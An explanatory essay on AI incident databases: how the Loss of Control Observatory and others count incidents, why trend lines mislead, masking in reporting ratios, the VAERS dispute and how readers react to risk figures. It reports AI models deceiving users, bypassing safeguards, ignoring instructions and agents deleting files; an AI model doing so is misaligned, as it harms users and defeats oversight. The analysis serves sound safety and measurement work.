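In their study, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for posts that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deception or alarm. They told the first screening model to let doubtful posts through. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each of the 183,420 posts that passed from 0 to 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when unsure. A score of 5 means there is clear evidence of misbehaviour and ordinary error is a less likely explanation. Only posts scoring 5 or more counted towards the study's 698 incidents.

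Two experts also scored 52 of the posts. Their agreement with each other, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.70, far higher than the 0.31 for MIT's reviewers on severity, and the model's kappa with the experts' consensus was 0.77. The scores seem reasonable, but 516 of the 698 incidents scored 5, the minimum to be counted. If users started posting clearer screenshots, many posts that would have scored 4 would score 5, and the count would rise without any change in how AI systems behave. The Observatory could partly check for this by separately charting the 182 incidents that scored 6 or more.

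The researchers compared the growth in incidents with the growth in general discussion:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

Growing complaints do not explain the rise in incidents well, but a switch from chatbots to agents might. Companies released several widely used agents during those months, and an agent with access to someone's files can do things worth posting about that a chatbot can't. If many users switched, incidents would have grown faster than complaints even if no agent's behaviour had got worse. The rise's high statistical significance makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't help to choose among the others.

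Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reliably track changes in how prone models are to misbehave. They also warn that X over-represents technology workers and AI enthusiasts, that confidentiality stops many professionals from posting, and that less technical users may not recognise what they have seen. They think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count. These biases would not distort the trend much if they stayed constant, but there is little reason to expect that while agents spread to new kinds of user.

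### The July "record"

The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up 93.67% from June, according to Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*. That implies 158 in June. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) described models deceiving users "at record pace", and the outlet published a second article, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), the same day.

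But the last month of the original study had 319 incidents. That "month" ran for 32 days, from 9 February to 12 March, so the fair comparison is by day:

| Period | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February to 12 March | 319 | 10.0 |
| June | 158 | 5.3 |
| July | 306 | 9.9 |

July might still be a record for a calendar month, or the Observatory might have changed its screening since March, in which case nobody should compare the two figures. Otherwise, July only returned to the level of late winter. June also looks unusually low. Daily News gives a total of 1,664 incidents by August. If they all happened between January and July, the first five months averaged 240 each. If some happened in August, the average was lower. A reader who saw the whole year on a chart would probably have noticed a dip and a recovery, whereas the headlines reported a doubling.

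Journalists also treated a rise in reports as a rise in the behaviour itself. In March, Common Dreams wrote that chatbots were scheming "nearly five times as often as they did in October", which would be true only if use and reporting had stayed the same. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) said that deceptive actions were "becoming more common in the real world", although it did explain that someone has to notice an incident, recognise that it matters and post it before the Observatory can count it. PhoneArena (2026) attributed the call for emergency powers to "UK regulators", but it came from the Observatory, which a think tank runs with government funding.

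InternetUA's Ukrainian-language article *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) contains the clearest caveat. Its headline is about cases doubling in a month, but the article includes the Observatory's explanation that the figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to talk about problems. The Observatory could put this one-sentence explanation in the same line as the count.

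The Observatory reports that a growing proportion of incidents are more severe. This is a better reason for concern than the rising total, because a general increase in posting would not by itself change the proportions. But people may be especially keen to post dramatic cases once the subject is in the news, so the severity figures need the same checks as the total.

### The AI Index's yearly totals

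Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, takes its yearly incident totals from the AI Incident Database. The 2024 edition counted 123 incidents in 2023, about 32% more than the year before. The 2025 edition counted 233 in 2024 and called this a record high and a 56.4% increase. In a headline, either phrase sounds like a measurement of how much more dangerous AI has become.

If recorded incidents rose 56.4% to 233 in 2024, the total for 2023 was 149, but the 2024 edition gave 123. Editors probably added the other 26 incidents after that edition came out. If so, the 56.4% rise compares a new count for 2024 with a count for 2023 that editors had an extra year to add to. The totals as first published, 123 and 233, give a rise of 89%. The 56.4% figure may therefore understate the growth in recorded incidents, and it does not measure growth in harm.

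The 2023 edition used a different database, AIAAIC, which also collects controversies. A single line joining the totals from all three editions would therefore reflect the switch in databases as well as changes in the world.

### What bends a trend line

| Cause | Effect on the line | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Reports jump after a news story, and many concern old events | Check whether the usual gap between event and report has lengthened, and whether unrelated complaints rose too |
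| More users | The count rises even if each use is as safe as before | Divide by exposure |
| Wider collection | A new language, website or search finds incidents that editors used to miss | Recount using only the original sources |
| Changed definitions | A new rule or screening model accepts different cases | Apply the old and new versions to the same sample |
| Late entry | The latest months look too low | Save a copy of the data every month and compare periods at the same age |
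| Backfilling | A search of old news raises past totals, or the latest total if the chart uses entry dates | Record which search found each entry, and chart by event date |

The check for publicity explained most of Toyota's surge in complaints. It works badly when a story prompts people to report new events faster, so the comparison with unrelated complaints is also useful.

When a language model screens the posts, replacing it partway through a series can change which posts are counted even if nobody edits the rules, and the change can be easy to miss. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested nine models before choosing Opus 4.6, and the models' agreement with the experts ranged from "fair" to 0.77, which was Opus's score. AI companies regularly retire old models, so an operator should run the old and new models on the same few months of posts while both are available, then publish both counts.

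Late entry has the opposite effect to most of these, because it makes the present look safer. Suppose that 100 recordable incidents happen every quarter, and that editors enter 40 of them in the same quarter, 30 in the next, 20 in the one after and 10 in the fourth. At the end of the year, the database would show:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
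| Incidents that happened | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Incidents entered so far | 100 | 90 | 70 | 40 |

A chart can appear to show a 60% fall over the year when the number of incidents has not changed, because editors have so far entered only 40 of the latest quarter's 100 incidents. If past data show that editors usually enter 40% of incidents in the same quarter, they can divide those 40 incidents by 0.4 to estimate the eventual total of 100. That estimate will be wrong if the delay has changed, for example because a new volunteer has cleared a backlog, so it needs a range and a label marking it as an estimate.

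### Numbers in the order they were added

The AI Incident Database numbers incidents in the order editors add them, so a higher number doesn't mean a later event. Incident 1509, a Somerset man's loss of £140,000 to a deepfake investment scam, has a recorded date of 1 January 2020, while incident 1508 dates from May 2026.

Atherton lists the 148 incidents that editors added between May and July 2026 and gives the recorded date of nearly all of them. Here are the dates of the first 122:

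| When the incident happened | Number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 47 |
| January to April 2026 | 31 |
| May to July 2026 | 41 |
| No date given | 3 |

Only about a third of the 122 incidents happened in the three months when editors added them. A chart based on entry dates would put all of them in those months, including a wrongful arrest from 2021. A chart based on event dates would omit incidents from those months that editors had not yet processed. Atherton mentions that several notable cases involving AI agents in late July had to wait for the next roundup.

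The total also reflects what editors decided to research, such as the Kosovo election deepfakes, and Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. Atherton counted just over 60 new incidents in June and July 2025, or about 30 a month, compared with about 49 a month in the 2026 batch. The number of incidents editors added each month therefore rose by about 60%, partly because they searched Kosovo's local news, but this doesn't show that AI incidents became 60% more common.

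Searches like this are worth doing because they record harms that the international press ignored. Editors just need to tag the entries each search adds, so that anyone can plot the trend with and without them.

### Comparing shares of reports

When exposure is unknown, analysts often look at shares instead of counts. MIT reports that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell. These shares are a good description of how the database's contents changed, but they don't show that systems became more reliable. If reliability failures rose from 50 out of 100 incidents to 60 out of 300, their share would still fall from 50% to 20%.

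Drug regulators use shares to look for signals. The proportional reporting ratio compares a harm's share of the reports about one product with its share of the reports about all other products:

**ratio = (reports of the harm ÷ all reports, for one product) ÷ (reports of the harm ÷ all reports, for the others)**

Suppose a database holds 200 reports about coding agent A, 40 of which concern deleted files, and 800 reports about other agents, 60 of which concern deleted files.

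- Agent A: 40 ÷ 200 = 20%
- Other agents: 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5%
- Ratio: 20 ÷ 7.5 = 2.67

The share of reports that involve deleted files is 2.67 times as large for A as for its competitors. Drug safety reviewers commonly look closer when a ratio like this is 2 or more and based on at least a few cases. The calculation doesn't require usage figures, and if A's popularity doubled every kind of report about it, the ratio would stay the same (80 ÷ 400 is still 20%).

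Publicity can still distort the ratio. A famous story about A deleting someone's thesis would prompt more reports specifically about deleted files, and the ratio would rise. It would also rise if A's developer fixed unrelated faults. If the other reports about A fell from 160 to 60 while the 40 about deleted files remained, the ratio would double to 5.33, even though A was deleting no more files than before. Nor does a ratio of 2.67 mean that A is 2.67 times as likely to delete a file. A could be the safest agent on the market per hour of use and still have a high ratio because it has few other problems.

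### Masking

The ratio depends on the comparison group as well. Now add agent Z, which has 400 reports, 300 of them about deleted files. The comparison group grows to 1,200 reports, of which 360 concern deleted files:

- Agent A: 40 ÷ 200 = 20%
- Other agents, including Z: 360 ÷ 1,200 = 30%
- Ratio: 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67

A's ratio has dropped from 2.67 to 0.67, although nothing about A has changed. An analyst who checked only for ratios above 2 would now miss it. In this effect, called masking, Z's problem hides the same problem in other products, while remaining obvious itself with a ratio of 7.5 (75% against 10% for the other products).

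AI databases are especially prone to masking because a few products attract much of the coverage. If ChatGPT accounted for most reports of chatbots encouraging delusions, a companion app with a real problem could look ordinary by comparison. Analysts can check for masking by removing the largest products from the comparison group one at a time and seeing which ratios change. With enough products and harms, some ratios will cross any threshold by chance, so analysts should read the reports behind a newly revealed signal rather than announce it as a result.

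### The 2026 dispute over Covid vaccines

Masking was the subject of a Senate hearing on 29 April 2026. *PSI Chairman Johnson Releases Report* (2026), from Senator Ron Johnson's office, accompanied about 600 pages of records and an interim report by the majority staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which Johnson chairs. The staff allege that FDA officials learned in early 2021 of a better way to find signals in VAERS and did not adopt it.

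The FDA was using empirical Bayesian data mining. Like the proportional reporting ratio, this method compares the number of reports about one vaccine with the number expected from the rest of the database, but it shrinks ratios based on only a few reports. Covid vaccines produced an enormous number of reports in 2021. If two of them caused the same side effect, each would raise the other's baseline, just as agent Z raises agent A's.

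Lucas's *Senate Report* (2026), an article for the conservative Daily Signal, recounts the staff's version. In that version, Ana Szarfman, then a senior medical officer at the FDA, worked with William DuMouchel, then Oracle's chief statistician, on a method that allowed for masking, and it identified "dozens" of statistically significant signals for the Covid vaccines. In Johnson's account, carried in KFIZ's *The Story the Media* (2026), officials received a warning about masking in March 2021, and 26 days later the updated algorithm revealed 25 serious signals.

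*Chairman Johnson Opening Statement* (2026) accuses officials of choosing the older system because it concealed signals, and calls this a cover-up. *Wiseman Testimony* (2026) argues more narrowly that masking is one of several weaknesses in how the agencies look for signals in VAERS. The Fulcrum quotes the staff report on officials' "growing concern about [Szarfman's] access to the safety data".

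The agencies had answered some of Johnson's earlier questions about these methods. In a September 2022 letter, which WisPolitics reproduces in part, the CDC told Johnson that its proportional reporting ratios were "generally consistent" with the FDA's data mining and revealed no additional unexpected signals. Johnson objected that the CDC's tables listed hundreds of adverse events, and asked how it had decided which were unexpected. According to The Daily Signal, the CDC referred questions about the Bayesian method in March 2023 to the FDA, which performed that analysis.

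The strength of the CDC's answer depends on its comparison group. If both agencies compared each Covid vaccine with all other vaccines, including the other Covid ones, masking could have affected both sets of results, and their agreement would prove little. If the CDC compared Covid vaccines only with older vaccines, the agreement would be good evidence that the FDA had not missed much. One answer to Johnson's objection is that a table can list hundreds of events that doctors already expect, such as fever and sore arms, but the CDC would have to show which events it classified as expected.

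The staff report's statistical point is sound, because masking is a real effect and the conditions for it existed in 2021. The accusation of a deliberate cover-up needs much more evidence, because officials might also have hesitated to adopt a new method in the middle of a vaccination campaign for fear of false alarms. A signal is not necessarily a side effect, and the CDC could test the 25 signals with the health records in its Vaccine Safety Datalink. Masking cannot affect those tests, because they don't depend on the mix of reports in VAERS, but researchers first have to think of looking for a particular illness.

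The FDA could have run both methods and published both results, explaining why they differed. An AI database that publishes ratios should do this from the start, naming the comparison group and showing each ratio with and without the largest product. Otherwise someone will eventually discover the difference and reasonably ask why nobody mentioned it.

### Rules for charts

- **Chart both dates.** The main chart should use the date of the event. A second chart, by date of entry, shows how busy the editors were. Incidents without a known date need their own bar.
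- **Mark every break.** When the sources, definitions or screening model change, the line should stop and a new one should start, with a note on the chart itself. If both methods ran for a while, the chart should show the overlap.
- **Treat recent months as provisional.** They should be paler or dotted until the saved monthly copies suggest that about 90% of entries have usually arrived. Percentage changes should compare periods at the same age.
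- **Keep a constant-source series.** Editors can search a fixed list of outlets with fixed terms every month, and chart those results separately from everything else they find.
- **Show at least a year.** A single month's rise or fall is a poor headline, particularly when the month before was unusual.

The constant-source series will usually be smaller and less striking than the full count. As some of its outlets close, editors can choose replacements and run the old and new lists together for a few months. People's habits can also change while the list stays fixed. The Observatory's first study used X as its only source throughout, but X users may have become more willing to post about agents during that time. The comparison with general discussion is therefore worth keeping even when the sources never change.

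If its screening had not changed since March, the Observatory could have captioned its July figure: "We found credible evidence of 306 incidents in posts on X in July, or about 10 a day. This is up from 5 a day in June and about the same as in February and March. We do not know how many AI agents were in use."

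## How readers respond to warnings, stories and numbers

Even when a caption gives useful context, readers may misunderstand it, or understand it and be frightened anyway. People use the word "panic" for mistaken beliefs, exaggerated fear and harmful action. Suppose a patient reads that a database holds 40 reports of deaths involving hospital AI software for detecting sepsis. The patient might wrongly believe that investigators had confirmed all 40, become terrified of hospitals that use the software, or refuse urgent treatment there. Designers need to know which of these is happening, because a clearer label might correct the belief without reducing the fear.

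### Mass panic and the spread of concern

Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, explains that most definitions of panic describe either extreme, groundless fear or flight in which people abandon ordinary social rules. Both are rare, even in disasters. Swedish radio once broadcast a fictitious news programme about a nuclear accident, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. Researchers who surveyed the audience found that fewer than 10% had believed the programme at all, fewer than 1% had reacted in any visible way, and nobody had fled.

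Officials who expect panic may withhold bad news. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the plant's operators played down the danger to "ease the level of panic and concern". Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, argues that withholding bad news for this reason creates distrust. The US Army, for example, said no chemicals could escape while it destroyed its old chemical weapons. After mustard gas and sarin escaped, it assured people there had been no danger, and researchers found that many people did not trust its promises.

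According to the theory of social amplification of risk, news outlets, campaigners and officials strengthen or weaken a warning as they pass it on, so concern can be far out of proportion to the harm. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a loop in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Some people repeat the claim because others seem to believe it, and some keep their doubts quiet to avoid disapproval. AI databases can add to this loop. A reader who found the Loss of Control Observatory's July total in the OECD's monitor as well might think that two databases had independently confirmed it.

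These findings are compatible because disaster researchers mostly study what people do in immediate danger, while an availability cascade changes what people believe over weeks or months. So mistaken beliefs can be common even though mass flight is rare. Sun (2013) suggests in *Disaster Mythology and Availability Cascades* that myths about how people behave in disasters may themselves have spread through a cascade.

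### Reading 31 reports about the HPV vaccine

The experiment that comes closest to testing an incident database used reports from VAERS. Scherer, Shaffer and colleagues (2016), in *Can the vaccine adverse event reporting system be used*, hoped that showing people its contents would increase their trust. They randomly assigned 1,259 adults to three groups. Everyone read the CDC's two-page information sheet on the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. The second group also read an explanation of VAERS and learned that in 2013 it had received reports of 24 disabilities and seven deaths after about 10 million vaccinations. The third group read all of this and the 31 detailed reports.

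The Communication Initiative's *Can the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System Be Used* gives the percentages in the table. The average scores come from a preliminary analysis of 1,230 participants by Scherer, Shaffer and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing Vaccine Acceptance*.

| What participants read | Would vaccinate a 12-year-old | Average willingness (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Information sheet only | 73% | 4.41 |
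| Sheet, explanation of VAERS and totals | 78% | 4.67 |
| Sheet, explanation, totals and 31 reports | 61% | 3.93 |

On the six-point willingness scale, people who read the detailed reports scored 0.27 standard deviations below those who read only the sheet, and 0.42 below those who saw the sheet and the totals. By the usual convention, these are small to moderate effects. The totals alone raised willingness by 0.15 standard deviations, a gain small enough to need replication. The detailed reports also reduced trust in the CDC, but by less, about 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations.

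Most participants who read the reports thought the vaccine had caused few or none of the seven deaths. About 40% blamed it for none, and only 2% blamed it for all seven. Healio's *Access to detailed VAERS reports reduces vaccine acceptance* (2016) quotes a press release in which Scherer said that stories can influence people who "don't completely believe them". That is a reasonable interpretation, but these percentages don't show that people who blamed the vaccine for no deaths became less willing to use it. The other 60% blamed it for at least one death, and they could account for the whole drop in willingness.

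The researchers considered several explanations for the drop. Vivid accounts might put people off a vaccine even when they do not blame it, and medical jargon might make them less sure of their decision. Readers might also have interpreted the reports to fit their existing views. People who already disliked vaccines were more likely to blame this one, but the researchers doubted that such interpretation explained the drop, because the reports' effect would then have varied with readers' prior views.

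The result suggests that an explanation at the top of the page will not solve the problem. Willingness to vaccinate still fell in the third group, which had the explanation of VAERS and the figure of 10 million vaccinations. Specialist journalists can also confuse a report with a confirmed injury. Healio's article on the experiment described the 24 reported disabilities as "vaccine-related".

However, participants had to read all 31 reports, whereas a visitor to a website might open two or three. The experiment also measured what people said they would do, not whether they vaccinated a child. No group saw reports with causality grades beside them, so nobody knows whether grades would have reduced the effect.

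### A mother's story on television

A single story had much less effect in *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination* (Kuru, Stecula and colleagues, 2021). The researchers showed each of 2,345 American adults one of six videos. They had edited five of these from real news coverage of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and the sixth, a control, was about aspirin. In one video, a mother said her son had suffered severe side effects and that she would not vaccinate her second child. In another, Anthony Fauci, a senior government scientist, explained the evidence that the vaccine is safe and effective. A third showed parents whose children had caught measles or could not have the vaccine. The remaining two each combined the mother's story with one of the other two vaccine videos.

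The researchers had predicted that the mother's story would make people more wary of the vaccine. On its own, the story did not significantly change how risky they thought the vaccine was or whether they would encourage other parents to use it. It may have slightly reduced support for vaccination policies. Fauci's message lowered perceived risk by 0.17 points on a scale from 1 to 4.25, while the parents' stories about measles made little difference.

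Fauci's message seemed less effective after the mother's story, but this result was weak and appeared on only some measures. The press release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, where several of the researchers worked, states it more firmly than the paper. In it, one researcher recommends giving the public statistics early, before vivid stories take hold. That may be good advice, but the experiment did not test it, because both combined videos began with the mother.

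The two experiments do not contradict each other, because one used a single video about a boy who survived and the other used 31 written reports that included seven deaths. Together they suggest that one alarming entry may have little effect, while a long list of them may have a real effect. The experiments also differed in format, so it is unclear whether the number of stories, their severity or the format mattered most.

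### What the public knew about VAERS

Surveys in 2022 found that most Americans did not know what a death report in VAERS means. Jamieson and colleagues report the answers when people were asked whether investigators had confirmed that Covid vaccines caused the reported deaths:

| | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed (wrong) | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Not confirmed (right) | 19% | 22% | 27% |
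| Not sure | 74% | 70% | 63% |

More people had an opinion by August, but the share of them who gave the right answer was about 73% in all three surveys. Further coverage of VAERS seems to have persuaded some people of the right answer and others of the wrong one.

In April, 55% of those who thought the deaths were confirmed also believed that the vaccines had killed thousands of Americans. Misunderstanding VAERS could have led them to that belief, but people who already held it might equally have assumed that an official database would confirm it.

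The surveys also found that only 34% of people knew that an "adverse event" can be either serious or minor. Readers may make the same mistake if an AI database calls both a fatal crash and a misread name an "incident" without showing how serious each one was.

### The proposal to rename VAERS

Jamieson and colleagues blame part of the confusion on the name Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which suggests that the events are serious and caused by vaccines. In 2023 they proposed "Vaccine Safety Watch: Incident Reporting System". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Improving Public Understanding of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* describes a 2024 version of the proposal, in which the preferred name is "Vaccine Safety Sentinel". Jamieson and colleagues also want officials to describe the data as "raw" and the events as "unconfirmed".

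Psychiatrists in Japan replaced a word for schizophrenia that meant "mind-split disease" with one that meant "integration disorder". Within three years, the share of cases in which patients learned their diagnosis rose from about 37% to 70%. This is evidence that a name can change what doctors are willing to say, but not that it can teach readers of an incident database the difference between a report and a proven cause.

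They test the wording with a thought experiment, asking whether a tweet by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. that cited "7 deaths" among vaccinated teenagers would have misled fewer people if it had said "7 unconfirmed deaths". It might have, but "unconfirmed deaths" could also suggest that officials did not know whether the teenagers were dead. "Seven reported deaths, cause not established" would be clearer.

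AI databases already use the word "incident", but journalists still treated the Observatory's incidents as a direct measure of how AI systems behave. Jamieson and colleagues say one advantage of the new name is that it would "prime the positive" by emphasising safety, but that emphasis might also reassure readers too much without helping them understand the data.

### Ranges, hedges and trust

Editors may worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers stop trusting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or read that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

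The table combines the results of the four experiments, which also covered climate change, tigers and migration. Each figure is the difference, in standard deviations, from the group that saw no uncertainty.

| Effect on readers | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 (no clear effect) | −0.21 |

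Giving a range slightly reduced readers' trust in the number and barely reduced their trust in its source, while a vague sentence reduced both more. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found similar effects for ranges around Covid statistics in an experiment with 10,519 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*.

The exact wording also mattered. In the third experiment, participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but giving the range without the central figure did. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect, because readers did not notice that it implied uncertainty. The same was true of the word "around" in the fourth experiment.

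The researchers then tested the idea in a live BBC News article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%. Readers who also saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure was slightly less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did. The 1,531 people who answered already had high trust in the statisticians, so the result might not hold for a new AI database.

The exposure panel suggested earlier for chatbots and self-harm therefore needs a range. Many readers will take its current wording, "about 4 million harmful responses", as a firm figure. Mengesha and colleagues assume that the true total is probably between half and double their estimate, so the panel should read "4 million (probably between 2 and 8 million)".

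These experiments measured trust rather than understanding, and readers should have less trust in a number when it is little better than a guess. The results also do not show that "allegedly" in an incident title is harmful, since that word casts doubt on a claim about an event, not on the size of a number.

### Numbers without their denominators

Denominator neglect is the tendency to notice the number of cases and give too little weight to the size of the group they came from. Nine deaths among 10 million users may sound worse than two among a million, although the second rate is more than twice as high. One remedy is to give both rates per million users. Another is an icon array, a grid of small figures with the affected ones coloured in. Doctors use icon arrays to explain the risks of treatments.

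An icon array would suit the estimate that about 33 in 100 relevant chatbot conversations drew a harmful response, but not rare harms. The 31 events in the HPV experiment came to about one per 323,000 vaccinations, so even a grid of 10,000 figures would contain no coloured ones, and readers might conclude that the harm never happens. For rates that low, a plain sentence or a comparison with a familiar risk would probably work better.

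The HPV experiment offers only indirect support for printing denominators. Willingness to vaccinate did not fall among people who saw the totals together with the 10 million vaccinations, but no group saw the totals alone. The explanation of VAERS might have reassured people as much as the denominator did.

### Openness about drawbacks

Health officials face a similar choice between reassuring people and telling them about a product's faults. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read either vague reassurance about a vaccine or a clear description of its good or bad features. Clear descriptions of bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing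 to take it, and it led to less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

Petersen and colleagues compared clear statements with evasive ones, whereas participants in the HPV experiment who read the reports had to interpret raw cases that nobody had resolved. This difference may explain why more disclosure reduced trust in the HPV experiment but not in theirs. An authority may gain trust by stating a known drawback plainly and lose some by releasing evidence without a conclusion. If so, an AI database should put its editors' assessment next to the evidence.

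Sceptical readers may also trust balanced messages more than persuasive ones. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared a message designed to persuade people to have a Covid vaccine with one that set out benefits, risks and uncertainties. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, readers overall found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine trusted it slightly more.

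*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid vaccines. Almost 35% said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 91% blamed incomprehensible messages, and about 61% felt key information was missing. People are not always good judges of why they changed their minds, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments, but it is consistent with their results.

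### How crashes changed attitudes to self-driving cars

Most people will learn about AI incidents from the news rather than a database. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) calls news reports one of the public's main sources. The best evidence on how such news changes attitudes comes from coverage of crashes.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that began about two weeks before the crash and ran until the end of April, with 1,409 responses. After the crash, people's general impression of self-driving cars, trust, acceptance and sense of safety all dropped significantly. All of these recovered in about a month except the sense of safety, which was still below its earlier level when the survey ended. Different people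 answered before and after the crash, so part of the change may reflect who happened to reply.

AAA, an American motoring organisation, surveyed drivers over a longer period. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, reports that the share of drivers too afraid to ride in a self-driving car fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December. After the Uber crash it rose to 73%, according to The Truth About Cars' *In Wake of Crashes, Public Confidence in Self-driving Cars Pulls a U-Turn* (2018). Both headlines use the word "U-turn", but fear was still below its early 2017 level.

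An earlier death had less effect. A driver died in May 2016 while using a Tesla's driver-assistance system, and the news broke at the end of June. Fortune (2016) reported that consumer interest in self-driving cars then fell by about three percentage points in one survey, while awareness of the technology rose by about ten.

None of this looks like mass panic, and some of the extra fear was reasonable, because a death caused by a small test fleet is evidence that the fleet may be dangerous. The recovery in trust is harder to justify, because it came long before the official investigation ended. People may simply have stopped thinking about the crash.

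There is less evidence about other kinds of AI. Šabanović and Kapadia (2025) had 364 people evaluate an AI classifier that made mistakes at different points in a sequence. Trust depended on the timing and severity of the errors as well as on overall accuracy. This suggests that the order of entries on a database's front page could matter, but the participants saw the errors firsthand instead of reading about them. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) examines news about AI's progress rather than its failures.

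People who design AI reporting systems have also paid little attention to readers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out seven dimensions of design, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards, but none of the seven is how the public interprets the results.

### Accuracy as the aim

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how people read an AI incident database, so every design choice relies partly on analogies, some much closer than others.

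| Design choice | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lead with totals and an explanation, not a long run of case reports | A randomised experiment with a real reporting database | It covered one vaccine, and participants had to read every report |
| Give a central estimate with a range | Several large experiments and a test on a news site | They measured trust, mostly in official statistics |
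| State known harms plainly | Large experiments in two countries | They tested statements about vaccines, not individual incidents |
| Use icon arrays for common harms | Practice in medicine | No test with AI incidents |
| Change the name or add "unconfirmed" | An analogy and a thought experiment | No test of whether readers understand more |
| Show causality grades and separate severity fields | Known misreadings of databases without them | No test of whether readers use them correctly |

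The vaccine experiments mostly measured success by whether people accepted the vaccine. Public health officials have good reason to care about acceptance, since refusing a safe vaccine can lead to deaths, but it is a poor measure of understanding. In 1999, parents who became wary of RotaShield after reading 15 reports of bowel obstruction would have been right, and a page that reassured them would have exposed more infants to harm. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, a randomised trial, found that the way a message frames the risk can make people more willing to be vaccinated. The same techniques could presumably make a dangerous product look acceptable.

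People can also die because they are not alarmed enough. When fire broke out at a Kentucky supper club in 1977, customers at first filed calmly towards the exits, and 165 people died. Clarke uses the fire as evidence against the myth of panic, and concludes that more people would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner.

An AI database has even less reason than a vaccine programme to aim for calm, because its operators have no single behaviour to encourage. One reader may be right to stop using a companion app, while another would be wrong to refuse a hospital's well-tested software. Fear and harmful decisions are still worth measuring, because even accurate information can cause them and a different layout might reduce them. But the main aim should be for readers' concern to follow the evidence, rising when the harm rate rises and not when the only change is an increase in reporting.

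## Deciding what to publish, when, and with whose names

Readers can match their concern to the evidence only if they can see it. Database operators must decide when to publish a report, whether to review it first, whether to name the company, and who may download the data. Each option has a good argument for it and a drawback.

| Option | Best argument for it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | People can avoid a danger that is still present, and nobody can bury the report | A mistake about the product or the cause spreads before anyone corrects it |
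| Publish after a delay | Editors can check the facts, and the company can reply or fix a flaw | The product may harm more people in the meantime |
| Raw reports | Outsiders can find patterns that the editors missed | Readers may take allegations for findings |
| Reviewed summaries | Readers see what is known and what is doubtful together | Review is slow and expensive, and reviewers can be wrong or biased |
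| Named companies | Customers can choose, and companies have a reason to improve | Companies may look less hard for problems |
| Anonymous companies | Companies and their staff may report more candidly | Nobody can avoid the product or notice a repeat offender |
| Open download | Any researcher can test the database's conclusions | Anyone can republish the data without its caveats |
| Controlled access | Researchers can study records too private to post online | Whoever grants access can favour friendly researchers |

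An operator can publish some reports sooner than others. If a chatbot is telling users to double a medicine dose, the operator should publish a warning the same day, even if nobody knows why it happens. The operator can wait for the company's reply before publishing a disputed claim that the company knew about the fault.

Naming companies is the hardest choice. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases where publicity seems to have helped. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit exposed them. Naming does not always discourage reporting. The FAA opened its bird-strike data, including airports' names, in 2009, and Wei and Heim cite Dolbeer's 2015 estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial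 aircraft were being reported to the agency. But few people blame airlines for bird strikes, whereas a company that reports its chatbot's part in a suicide may face a lawsuit.

### What the law collects and who sees it

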